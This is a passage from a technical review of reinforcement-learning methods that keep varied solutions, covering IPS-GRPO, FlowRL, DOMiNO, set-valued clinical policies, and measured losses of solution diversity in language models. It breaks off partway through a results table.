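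A GFlowNet is guaranteed to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward once it has learned the correct flows, but training may not achieve this. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) warns that training becomes intractable if the good outcomes share no structure that the model can use to guess where to find more. *GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting GFlowNet training, partly to detect mode collapse. It describes a typical check, in which developers measure how well the model's log probabilities for a reference set of objects correlate with the objects' log rewards.

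### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues also aim to produce outcomes in proportion to their reward, but without flows. According to their theorem, collapse is caused by the factor of probability in each outcome's update, so they cancel that factor by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome.

In the notation used for the theorem, outcome i has logit z_i, probability p_i and reward r_i. Its scaled reward is w_i = r_i/p_i. The algorithm treats w_i as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the expected scaled reward would be Σ p_k × r_k/p_k, which is just the sum of the rewards, and there would be nothing to improve. The usual policy gradient then gives

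dz_i/dt = p_i (w_i − Σ_k p_k w_k) = r_i − p_i R

where R is the sum of all the rewards. The update is zero when p_i = r_i/R, which is the reward-proportional distribution.

When the courier starts with A at 0.3, B at 0.2 and D at 0.5, and C is closed, R is 2. A's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.4, B's rises at 0.6 and D's falls at 1. B catches up with A, whereas under the ordinary update A's logit rose faster than B's.

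The new update is also the gradient of a simple objective, the sum of each reward times the logarithm of its outcome's probability. Raising z_i changes log p_i at the rate 1 − p_i and every other log p_k at the rate −p_i, so

d/dz_i Σ_k r_k log p_k = r_i − p_i R

Maximising this sum minimises the forward KL divergence between the reward-proportional target and the policy, so the objective strongly penalises giving any rewarded outcome a probability near zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that the exact update converges to the target, using a function equal to this sum divided by −R.

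IPS-GRPO, their version for language models, estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it appears in the group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, but six give one solution and two give another. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from this group. IPS-GRPO scales the rewards to 1.33 for the common solution and 4 for the rare one, and GRPO's usual normalisation turns these into advantages of −0.58 and 1.73. Ordinary GRPO would give these same advantages to wrong and correct answers, respectively, if only two of the eight were correct. IPS-GRPO therefore penalises the common solution as if it were wrong until the two solutions appear equally often.

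Like ordinary GRPO, the method cannot reinforce a solution that does not appear in the sampled group. It also needs a rule for deciding which answers count as the same solution.

### The grid experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on the same kind of grid. They report these distances from the target distribution:

| Method | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
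| FlowRL | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| IPS-GRPO | 0.003 | 0.00037 |

All the distances look negligible because they are evidently averages over cells. The total absolute difference between two distributions can be as high as 2, and Tiapkin and colleagues divide it by the number of cells. On an eight-by-eight grid, a policy that always stopped on one of the best cells would have a total difference of 1.77. Dividing by 64 gives 0.0276, which matches the result for GRPO and FlowRL. The two methods tie because all four best cells have the same reward, so collapsing onto any of them gives the same distance.

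On that reading, IPS-GRPO has a total difference of about 0.19. Half of the total difference is the share of probability that would have to move between outcomes to make the distribution proportional to reward, about 10 per cent for IPS-GRPO and 88 per cent for the other two methods.

The four-dimensional results are less clear. With eight cells per side, the average could not exceed 2/4,096, or 0.00049, so the grid must have been smaller or the average calculated differently. Either way, IPS-GRPO's distance is 71 per cent of the other methods', a much smaller improvement than in two dimensions.

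### Puzzles and molecules

The HypoSpace benchmark has puzzles with several valid answers, all of which a program can list. The model proposes causal graphs that fit experimental data, block structures that fit a view from above, or logical formulas that fit partial observations. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer. They then measured the percentage of valid answers that appeared when they sampled repeatedly:

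| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These gains are far larger than the variation between the five runs, and they are the best evidence for the method. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from IPS-GRPO adding variety and how much from GRPO removing it.

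The size of the gain also depends on the settings. For causal graphs, Sinha and colleagues tried five group sizes and three lower limits on the estimated probability, which prevent extreme rewards. Recovery ranged from 17.6 to 43.9 per cent across the 15 combinations, and the main result is the highest of these. The worst results came from groups of four, which barely improved on GRPO.

In drug design, the researchers replaced the learning algorithm in REINVENT with IPS-GRPO and counted unique molecules above a reward threshold. On a task that rewarded molecules a chemist could synthesise, the count rose from 5,695 to 7,371 at a threshold of 0.80 and from 418 to 1,580 at 0.85. On a stricter task that allowed only certain reactions, it rose from 1 to 1,478 at 0.80.

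Inverse scaling may not have caused these gains. It has an effect only when molecules repeat within a group. If they are all different, each has the same estimated probability, so every reward is multiplied by the same number, which GRPO's normalisation cancels. The experiment also had no ordinary GRPO run, which would have isolated the effect of changing the algorithm.

### What FlowRL matches

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the GFlowNet approach to reasoning in language models. It uses trajectory balance, a GFlowNet training rule that compares two products for every complete path: Z times the probability that the policy takes the path, and the object's reward times the path's backward probability. Training reduces the squared difference between their logarithms. For the path through "red" to red–blue, the products are 3 × 1/2 × 1/3 and 1 × 1/2, both 0.5. A second, smaller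 network estimates Z for each question.

FlowRL trains a model to sample answers in proportion to the reference model's probability times exp(β × reward), with β set to 15, rather than in proportion to the reward itself. Reward maximisation with a KL penalty of weight 1/15 has the same target distribution, which keeps the reference model's proportions among answers with equal reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that, on average, FlowRL's trajectory balance loss has the same gradient as the reverse KL divergence to this target. Before its practical adjustments, FlowRL therefore has the same objective as reward maximisation with a KL penalty.

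One of those adjustments changes the target considerably: FlowRL divides each log probability by the answer's length to keep long answers from destabilising training. If every answer has 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time), the loss is zero only when the model matches the target of a KL penalty with a weight of 1/15,000. That target almost completely excludes answers with slightly lower rewards.

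Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that the network estimating Z contributed little. Average accuracy was 35.61 per cent with the network and 36.19 per cent when they replaced its output with random numbers. Tiapkin and colleagues' analysis suggests why. When the training answers come from the current policy, log Z is a baseline subtracted from every answer's score, which affects the noise in the update but not its average. The network also made training unstable, with gradients above a million in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL replaces the network with an average over the group of answers, much as GRPO does. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way was rated 2,048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, which was 144 points above FlowRL.

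Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL improved average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 10.0 per cent over GRPO and 5.1 per cent over PPO, and produced more varied solutions. However, it recovered fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of HypoSpace's three tasks. FlowRL may therefore be a better way to train a reasoning model, but it may not reliably keep every solution.

### The objection about reverse KL

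Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, object that FlowRL still tends to settle on one solution because it minimises reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues chose reverse KL because they could sample from the policy but not from the target. Liu and colleagues, in contrast, say that minimising reverse KL to such a target encourages the policy to cover every high-reward solution.

Liu and colleagues are right about the optimum. Both directions of the divergence lead to the same distribution if the model can match the target and training reaches it, as GX-Chen and colleagues argued. The objection matters when either condition fails, as in Dymetman's experiments. But reversing the divergence would not make FlowRL produce answers with equal reward equally often, because their proportions come from the reference model.

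Li and colleagues' alternative, DMPO, changes both the target and the measure of distance. For each group of answers, it calculates target shares from the rewards alone, so answers with equal rewards get equal shares. It then adds a penalty to GRPO for the squared difference between those shares and the model's own. They present this as an approximation to forward KL, which they avoided because its gradients can become extremely large. Squared error avoids this problem but lacks forward KL's severe penalty for nearly dropping a solution.

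The penalty can also miss large imbalances, because DMPO compares average probabilities per token. Suppose two correct 100-token answers have average probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89 per token. The first answer is about three times as likely as the second, but DMPO calculates their shares as 50.3 and 49.7 per cent.

On a set of hard optimisation problems, DMPO scored 43.9 per cent on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1 per cent for GRPO. On a version with images, DMPO scored 43.1 per cent and GRPO 38.4. These results support the claim that DMPO explores better during training. They are only indirect evidence that the trained model keeps several solutions, since a model could score well by always giving one excellent answer.

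### Outcomes are not policies

All these methods spread probability over outcomes rather than over whole policies. For the courier with 100 districts, a policy drawn from the policy posterior makes the right choice in only about half of them, whereas a reward-proportional sampler treats each district as a separate problem and always chooses correctly.

A model can produce varied outcomes without varying how it reaches them. In Sinha and colleagues' grid with two equally good destinations, a model trained with IPS-GRPO reached both about equally often but used only a few of the available paths to each.

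A GFlowNet could sample whole policies if it built each policy one state at a time, with exp(return) as the reward. Zhang and colleagues' result about random rewards would then help. The average log reward would be the policy's expected return, so a GFlowNet that learned the correct flows from single noisy episodes would sample exactly from Tolpin's posterior. None of the experiments above tests this, and the number of possible policies would make it difficult except in small problems.

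## How are a few distinct near-optimal policies, or sets of acceptable actions, learned?

A person choosing between policies needs a short list rather than a distribution over thousands of outcomes. Some methods learn this list by training a few policies to behave as differently as possible while each still earns a good return. Others learn the sets of acceptable actions that make up a set-valued policy.

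### Difference as the goal, return as a constraint

DOMiNO, the method of Zahavy and colleagues, trains n policies at once on the following problem, where J is expected return and J* is the best possible return:

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ), subject to J(πᵢ) ≥ α × J* for every policy i

DOMiNO represents all n policies with a single latent-conditioned network. It compares them using numerical features φ (phi) of each state and action. For a simulated robot, these are its joint positions and velocities. A policy's expected features, ψ (psi), are the averages of these features over the states and actions it visits. If every combination of state and action had its own feature, ψ would equal the policy's occupancy. The diversity score is half the sum of the squared distances from each policy's ψ to the nearest other policy's ψ.

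The gradient of this score gives policy i a diversity reward for each action, where j is its nearest neighbour:

diversity reward = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Suppose the only features are whether the courier takes the north or the south road. One policy goes north on 60 per cent of trips and the other on 40 per cent, so their expected features differ by (0.2, −0.2). The first policy receives a reward of 0.2 for going north and −0.2 for going south, and the second receives the reverse. These rewards grow in magnitude as the policies move apart, reaching 1 and −1 when one always goes north and the other always goes south. If the two policies start out identical, the reward is zero everywhere, so they can only diverge by chance.

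The algorithm comes from a theory that guarantees convergence for convex problems. Maximising distance is not a convex problem, as Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge, so they rely on experiments to show that the algorithm works.

### Balancing the two rewards

Every policy except the one that provides the estimate of J* trains on a weighted average of the task reward and the diversity reward. A Lagrange multiplier sets each policy's weight on the task reward, which rises when the policy's return is below the required level and falls when it is above.

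A fixed weight would not have the same effect. Suppose only routes A and D are open, one policy always drives A, and the second must be as different as possible while earning at least 0.9. The best solution is to drive D on one trip in ten. For simplicity, let the diversity reward be 1 for D and 0 for A. The second policy then always drives A if the fixed weight on the task reward is above one half, and always drives D if it is below. No fixed weight makes the 90–10 mixture the single best choice. In Zahavy and colleagues' experiments, fixed weights likewise produced either good policies with little variety or varied policies with poor returns, while DOMiNO moved smoothly between the two as α changed.

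The example also shows a drawback of the constraint, since the second courier loses a tenth of the parcels just to be different. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that DOMiNO tends to settle close to the minimum return. In a second version, they reduce the diversity reward as the distance between policies approaches a chosen value, and reverse it beyond that value. Training can then focus on the task for policies that are already different enough.

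### Standing, walking and damaged robots

With α at 0.9 and ten policies, DOMiNO taught a simulated two-legged walker to stand on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread, and while stamping. Returns stayed near the required level for every set size tested, but neighbouring policies were closer together in larger sets. Lowering α usually allowed more variety, but not always in the walking task. Zahavy and colleagues suspect that walking that earns less reward is less stable and so has fewer distinct forms.

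They then changed the robot or its surroundings without retraining, for example by repeatedly disabling two joints for a short time. After each change, they ran each of the ten policies for ten episodes, picked the best and tested it for 40 more. The chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task reward when the changes were small. When they were large, every method's return fell, but the chosen policy's was 1.5 to 2 times as high as the single policy's. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did no better than one, so the gain did not come just from having ten to choose from. SMERL, Kumar and colleagues' earlier method, did about as well as DOMiNO once its extra weight was well tuned.

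In the comparison, DOMiNO gets 100 trial episodes on the changed robot, which the single policy does not need. In a separate test, about 30 episodes were enough for DOMiNO to beat the single policy.

### Adding policies one at a time

DOMiNO's forerunner, *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, uses the same kind of constraint but trains policies in sequence. The first maximises the task reward, and each later one maximises its difference from those already found. ("Successor features" is another name for expected features.)

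Because the policies are trained in order, diversity rewards are easy to compare. One reward pushes each new policy away from the average of the earlier ones. If one earlier policy leans left and another leans equally far right, their average is upright, so the reward does not push the new policy away from either. Rewarding distance from the nearest earlier policy avoids this problem, and it produced the most varied ways of standing. A third option trains the set to do well under the worst possible reward, but it stopped adding variety after about three policies. This can happen because a single stochastic policy can provably be optimal for that problem already. The researchers judged variety by watching videos, so these comparisons have no numerical score.

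Masood and Doshi-Velez also add policies one at a time, but they compare whole trajectories. A kernel gives each pair of trajectories a similarity between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two policies, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity within the first + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them

If routes A and B have similarity 0, a courier who always drives A and one who always drives B are at a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If the second courier instead chooses between A and B with a coin toss, the squared distance falls to 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Training adds a fixed multiple of this distance to the return, so it doesn't guarantee that each policy is near-optimal.

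In a test with a barrier between the start and the goal, this method found both routes around it. Ordinary training from ten random starts found only one route, and many runs never reached the goal.

Masood and Doshi-Velez also learned four treatment policies from the records of 9,860 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The policies differed in how aggressively they used drugs, but each had an estimated value of about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians. These similar values are less impressive because training on these records rewarded policies for making the recorded treatments likely, not for good outcomes, which pushed all four toward what the clinicians did.

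### Where these methods stand now

*Dual-Force* (2025) adapts DOMiNO's constrained problem to learning from recorded data. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) treats DOMiNO as the state of the art but finds that it explores too little when a robot has to handle objects. Different ways of pushing a cube involve different sequences of contact, and small random changes to the robot's actions rarely produce a new sequence, so the diversity reward rarely has a new behaviour to reinforce.

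To fix this, they first search over smooth paths for the whole movement, then train policies that can react to what happens. With the same number of simulated steps, this gave more varied solutions than DOMiNO on four robot tasks without reducing returns. They also base the required return on the highest return any policy has reached so far, so it never falls during training.

*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) trains a small population of policies, each with a reward that depends on the others. On tasks where the agent sees only pixels, the method matched the returns of ordinary training and produced much more varied behavior.

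*Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) gives robot models a diversity signal only when they succeed, and proves that the signal leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The signal therefore never makes a worse policy optimal, but it also creates no lasting preference for variety, so any benefit has to come from what the agent discovers during training.

### Left or right around an obstacle

A set-valued policy can fail in a way that a list of separate policies avoids, because it lets the agent mix actions that only work when followed consistently. Suppose a robot stands in front of the middle of a wall and must move two steps left or two steps right to get past. Getting past earns 1, reduced by 1 per cent for each step, so always going left or always going right earns 0.98. If the set allows both directions at every step, the robot can keep alternating between them, never get past and earn nothing.

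A designer might allow every action whose value is within 5 per cent of the best, assuming the robot behaves optimally afterwards. When the robot is one step to the right of the middle, continuing right earns 0.99. Turning back earns 0.97, because the robot then needs three steps. The rule therefore allows both directions everywhere. A single detour does keep the value within 5 per cent of the best, but the rule also allows the robot to repeat the same detour forever.

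Milani Fard and Pineau prevent this with their worst-case score. To calculate it, they reverse the sign of every reward and solve the problem using only the permitted actions. The best policy for the reversed rewards is the worst one for the original rewards, so a single calculation covers every combination of permitted actions. If the set allows both directions everywhere, its worst case is 0, so it fails.

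The robot can move in two directions from each of three positions, which gives six permissions. At most four are safe together. The designer can allow both directions from the middle and only the outward direction from each side. A second option is to allow only left from the middle and the left side, but both directions from the right side. The third option is the mirror image of the second. Combining any two of these sets brings back the endless loop.

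The guarantee also rules out some harmless behaviour. A robot that goes right, turns back once and then leaves on the left takes four steps and earns 0.96, which is within the margin. But a set that lets the robot start in either direction and turn back once also lets it turn back every time, because the permissions depend only on its position.

Adding an action cannot improve the worst case, since the previous worst choice is still available. When a set fails, the search can therefore skip every larger set that contains it. The search time can still grow exponentially.

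### Treatments for depression and hints for people

Milani Fard and Pineau applied the search to a trial of more than 4,000 patients with depression. The model had 19 treatments and up to four treatment steps, and it divided patients into four groups by severity. The reward was 1 for remission. The table shows how many treatments the policy allowed at the second step:

| Margin | Mildest group | Second | Third | Most severe | Search time |
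|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 s |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 s |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12.3 s |
| 2% | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 118.7 s |

These margins treat the estimated chances of remission as exact, but with so many treatments and groups, a difference of 1 or 2 per cent could easily be noise.

The researchers also tested whether hints from a set-valued policy helped people. Players clicked on words to move between Wikipedia pages and tried to reach as many pages as possible that contained a target word. Some saw highlighted words chosen by a policy with a margin of 10 per cent. The table gives the average number of successful pages:

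| Target word | Computer alone | Person alone | Person with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 |

The improvement over people without hints was statistically significant for the first three words. This is good evidence that people and the policy did better together than either did alone. But no group received only the single best action as a hint, so the experiment does not show that offering a choice caused the improvement.

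### Learning sets from experience

Milani Fard and Pineau's search needs a model of the environment. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, learn the sets from observed transitions instead. They adapt Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state:

1. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the best possible return from each state.
2. After each observed transition, the algorithm lists the actions in the new state whose estimated value is at least a fraction 1 − ζ (zeta) of that best return.
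3. It updates the value of the previous action as if the user will now choose the worst action on the list. If the list is empty, it assumes the best action instead.

Tang and colleagues call this rule near-greedy. They compare it with a conservative rule, which assumes that future decisions together will earn only a fraction 1 − ζ of the best return, whatever the sets allow.

Suppose treatment has three stages, with two options at each. Choosing the second-best option multiplies the chance of survival by 0.98, and the margin is 5 per cent. The rules allow these numbers of options:

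| Rule | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Worst case, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the best choices later | 2 | 2 | 2 | 94% |
| Conservative | 1 | 1 | 2 | 98% |
| Near-greedy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 96% |

The first rule breaks the 5 per cent limit because three small losses add up. The near-greedy rule stays within the limit and leaves more choice than the conservative rule, but all of that choice is at the later stages, because the value of an early action depends on what the sets allow afterwards. A doctor might prefer to have the choice at stage 1, which would be equally safe if one of the later stages had only one option.

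Tang and colleagues prove that if no state can recur and no reward is negative, the near-greedy rule has exactly one solution and the algorithm converges to it. With loops, there may be no solution, as in the wall example at a margin of 5 per cent. If the sets forbid turning back, the middle is a safe place to return to, so turning back qualifies and the rule adds it on both sides. The robot can then loop forever, so the value of turning back drops to zero and the rule removes it again. At a margin of 1 per cent, turning back never qualifies, so this problem does not arise. In tests on small problems with loops, the learned sets converged when the margin was small and future rewards counted for less. Tang and colleagues suggest removing the loops by including information about time or earlier visits in the state.

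### Sepsis treatment

Tang and colleagues used the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs, for their clinical test. Every four hours, the policy recommended one of five amounts of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died in hospital.

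With a margin of 5 per cent, half of the 750 health states had more than one acceptable treatment. The treatments in a set often had similar doses, and healthier patients had more options. For some patients, the highest doses of both counted as equivalent to doing nothing. The researchers suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference. Sparse data could also explain this, since a treatment needed to appear only five times in a state to be eligible.

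The researchers estimated the value of each policy from patients they had held back from training:

| Policy | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Single best action | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Sets with a 5% margin | 84.3 | 89.7 |

Tang and colleagues describe the loss as about 5 to 8 per cent, but these figures work out to losses of 8 per cent and 3 per cent. One estimator therefore suggests a loss above the intended limit. The estimates also assume that the user chooses at random from each set, which should reduce performance less than always choosing the worst action. The theorem doesn't apply here, because health states can recur and some rewards are negative. The results show that the method finds plausible alternatives, but not that every combination of them is safe.

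### Offering whole routes

*What are my options?* (Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) avoids mixing by offering the user complete routes. Its method, DNA, divides a map into overlapping square cells and forms corridors from chains of neighbouring cells. For each corridor, it trains a policy on a modified problem in which leaving the corridor early ends the episode with no further reward, and reaching the far end earns the best return available from there.

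DNA keeps a corridor if its policy earns at least a chosen fraction of the best return in the modified problem. An agent using the policy follows the corridor until it reaches the end or slips out, then switches to the best ordinary policy. Brindise and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, the real return is at least as high as the return in the modified problem. This is because an agent that slips out can still recover, whereas in the modified problem it would get nothing. For the robot at the wall, the two corridors would lead left and right. A robot that chose the right-hand corridor would keep going right until it got past the wall.

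The test of DNA used a simulated frozen lake with holes, where one move in ten slips sideways. Requiring 99 per cent of the best return left one corridor, and lowering the requirement to 90 per cent added a second. The agent reached the end of the first corridor in 48.6 per cent of attempts and the end of the second in 72.6 per cent. The best rates from two quality-diversity algorithms were 1 per cent and 38.2 per cent. The test covered one small map, and the number of possible corridors grows quickly with their length.

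### Who chooses the measure of difference?

In all these methods, the designer decides what counts as a different option before the user sees any. Brindise and colleagues leave the choice of useful corridors to future work. Braun and colleagues choose a measure of difference for each task. For pushing a cube, they compare the cube's paths, so the robot learns to push it in different directions. For pressing a button, they compare the robot's poses and the forces between its parts and the button, so it learns to press with different parts of its body.

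DOMiNO can learn its features instead, but the result still depends on them. Zahavy and colleagues trained some sets to differ in the robot's joint positions and velocities and others to differ in features learned by the network. They then scored both kinds of set on both measures:

| Score based on | Trained on joint features | Trained on learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint features | 1.21 | 1.01 |
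| Learned features | 2.14 | 2.35 |

Each kind of set scored modestly higher on the measure used to train it. Averaging can also hide differences altogether. For example, a leg that swings evenly around its resting position has the same average position and velocity as one that stays still.

Tang and colleagues' method does not measure how much actions differ, so a set may contain several similar doses and no real alternative. Masood and Doshi-Velez give the example of choosing between one large dose of a drug and several small ones, which matters if a patient is likely to forget some doses. Their method can compare states, actions or both. A designer who compared only the total amount of the drug would treat the two plans as the same and might never offer the patient a choice.

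## How much variety do language models lose in reinforcement learning, and what restores it?

Measured losses range from almost none to nearly all of a model's alternative solutions, depending on the task, the model and how researchers count solutions. In the broadest direct comparison, the best remedy was to keep training the model on every distinct solution it had found. Other remedies give rare correct answers more weight, or score several answers together and reward differences among them.

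### Varied wording, identical solutions

Developers often monitor variety with token entropy, the randomness of each next piece of text, averaged over an answer. But randomness in the text can increase while the solutions become more alike. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, with one fixed wording for each. The entropy of its complete answers is ln 2, or 0.69. If training leaves one method with ten equally likely wordings, the entropy rises to ln 10, or 2.30.

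Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the entropy of correct answers from the part contributed by wrong answers. The entropy of correct answers is the entropy of the strategies plus the average entropy of the wordings within each strategy. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six reinforcement learning methods. In all 12 models they compared, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones, so a fall in token entropy can just mean that the model makes fewer mistakes.

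Yu and colleagues measure variety by the effective number of modes (here, strategies), exp(H), where H is the entropy of the strategies among correct, validly reasoned answers. Two equally common strategies give 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1.38. After training, the 3-billion-parameter models kept between 84 and 99.9 per cent of their initial effective number, and the larger ones kept between 86 and 96 per cent.

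These percentages may understate the loss, because the effective number of strategies cannot fall below 1. A model that starts with 1.2 effective strategies and ends with one has lost all its variety, but it still retains 83 per cent of its starting number. The study also used only one training run per method and one family of models.

### What pass@k leaves out

If a model answers a question correctly with probability P, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − P)^k, regardless of how it divides P among different correct answers. A model that is correct half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6 per cent whether its correct answers are all the same or spread evenly over six different ones.

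Over a whole test, pass@k also depends on how evenly success is spread across questions. Suppose two models each have a single-attempt accuracy of 50 per cent on a two-question test. One always solves the first question and never the second, so its pass@64 is 50 per cent. The other solves each question half the time, so its pass@64 is almost 100 per cent. Yet both models may produce at most one distinct correct solution to each question. Pass@64 is therefore only indirect evidence of coverage of distinct correct solutions, although Lochab and colleagues describe it as capturing that coverage.

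d'Aliberti and colleagues instead measure the probability that two correct answers to the same question use different solutions. If q is each solution's share of the correct answers, this pairwise diversity is 1 − Σq². It is 0.83 for six equally common solutions and 0.18 for a 90–10 split. Dividing 1 by (1 − pairwise diversity) gives another effective number, which is 6 for the even spread but 1.22 for the 90–10 split, lower than the 1.38 from the entropy formula. Effective numbers from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

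### The ModeBench experiments

ModeBench, a benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, has five tasks in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. The last column gives the average number of known solutions per test question at the easiest of five difficulty levels.

| Task | What the model does | What makes a solution different | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | completes a colouring in which linked points differ | the colours chosen | 6.3 |
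| Countdown | combines three numbers to reach a target | the calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Python | writes a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | the divisors returned | 229 |
| MathIR | picks steps from a menu to solve an equation | the equations along the way | 5 |
| PantryPlan | picks ingredients that meet nutritional limits | the set of ingredients | 18 |

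The researchers trained models for eight passes over 384 questions per task and tested them on 128 others. One method was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. On a graph-colouring problem with six valid answers, Dr. GRPO made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate, but one colouring came to dominate its correct answers.

Pairwise diversity also fell in 14 of 15 combinations of task and training method for the 3-billion-parameter model. On average across tasks, it fell by 51 to 65 per cent in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and by about 99 per cent in a model with half a billion. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 73 of the 128 Python test questions in more than one way. After training, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

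The smallest model's result is a poor guide to larger ones, because its training sometimes broke down altogether. In Python, it eventually gave identical text in all eight attempts at a question. Only 1.5 per cent of its training groups contained both correct and wrong answers, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven much larger models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without training them. Averaged over tasks and levels, their effective numbers were between 1.17 and 1.47. On the third level of graph colouring, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but 95 per cent of pairs of answers to the same question were identical. An even spread would have given about 19 per cent. Even 512 attempts per question found an average of only 1.7 colourings at that level, and 1.3 of about 355 possible Python solutions.

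These tests show that the finished models have little variety on such puzzles, but they don't measure how much variety reinforcement learning removed. When the researchers reworded the MathIR problems to remove hints about how to solve them, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained almost one more distinct solution on average. Making the sampling more random also gave GPT-5.6 Sol more solutions but reduced its accuracy, and a similar change cut the accuracy of another model, Kimi K3, from 97 to 21 per cent.

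### Practising every solution equally

The remedy that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose is a form of replay, which means training again on past successes. It adds three steps to ordinary training:

1. The first time the model finds a new correct solution to a training question, the algorithm stores one example, up to 16 per question.
2. At each update, the algorithm moves to the next question that has stored solutions.
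3. It raises the probability of all the stored examples for that question, giving each the same weight however often the model found it.

If every solution has its own logit and the store holds k solutions, replay changes each stored solution's logit at a rate proportional to 1/k − p, where p is that solution's current probability. If the store holds the courier's routes A and B, and B's probability has fallen to 0.01, replay raises B's logit at a rate proportional to 0.49. The ordinary update multiplies B's advantage by its probability of 0.01, so it barely changes B's logit. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, in this idealised setting, no solution in a fixed store can disappear.

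They added replay to Dr. GRPO and to MaxRL, which gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. The table shows the average change after adding replay, with pass@8 in percentage points:

| Model size | Dr. GRPO: pass@8 | Dr. GRPO: pairwise diversity | MaxRL: pass@8 | MaxRL: pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +34 | +0.29 | +31 | +0.30 |
| 1 billion | +44 | +0.27 | +13 | +0.05 |
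| 3 billion | +28 | +0.13 | +15 | +0.09 |

Replay improved both accuracy and variety, and it added only 2.4 per cent to training time in the smallest model. Ordinary training with 50 per cent more samples still did not match replay.

Storing only the first correct solution it found to each question gave the smallest model much of the gain from full replay. Pairwise diversity rose from 0.004 to 0.22, compared with 0.37 for full replay, and pass@8 rose from 44 to 71 per cent, compared with 80 per cent. Replay helped partly by rescuing training runs that were failing, so its benefit may be smaller where ordinary training works well.

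Replay had mixed effects on a 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per task. In graph colouring, it raised pairwise diversity from 0.06 to 0.35 and pass@8 from 40 to 82 per cent. In MathIR, the model gave no correct answers by the end of ordinary training. With replay, it reached a pass@8 of 74 per cent but nearly always used the same solution. In PantryPlan, replay slightly reduced variety.

A strong KL penalty did better than replay on PantryPlan in the smallest model, with pairwise diversity of 0.93 against 0.56 and slightly higher accuracy. The untrained model already varied its choice of ingredients, and the penalty preserved that variety. On MathIR, the same penalty reduced pass@8 to 21 per cent, compared with 82 per cent with replay.

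### Giving rare correct answers more weight

UCPO, the method of Lochab and colleagues, needs no store of past answers. Like MARA and inverse probability scaling, it favours correct answers that the model rarely gives. For each question, it aims to maximise

ln P − τ × KL(u‖q)

where P is the probability of a correct answer, q is the distribution among correct answers, u is an even spread over them, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

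UCPO redistributes the total advantage that GRPO gives to the correct answers in a group. It divides a fraction 1 − τ of that advantage equally among the answers and the remaining τ in inverse proportion to each answer's probability. Suppose a courier takes route A three times as often as route B, and a group contains three successful trips by A and one by B. GRPO gives A 75 per cent of the total advantage and B 25 per cent. With τ at 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, UCPO gives A 70 per cent and B 30 per cent.

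A still gets the larger push, so its lead keeps growing. The exact gradient of the UCPO objective would also lower each route's logit in proportion to its probability, which would start to close the gap once the success rate passed 80 per cent. But the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, which cancels this effect. If each answer has its own logit, the practical version therefore slows the growth of A's lead by about a fifth at a given success rate but does not reverse it. Like GRPO, UCPO does nothing when every answer in a group is correct.

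Lochab and colleagues trained three models and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved:

| Model | GRPO, one attempt | UCPO, one attempt | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
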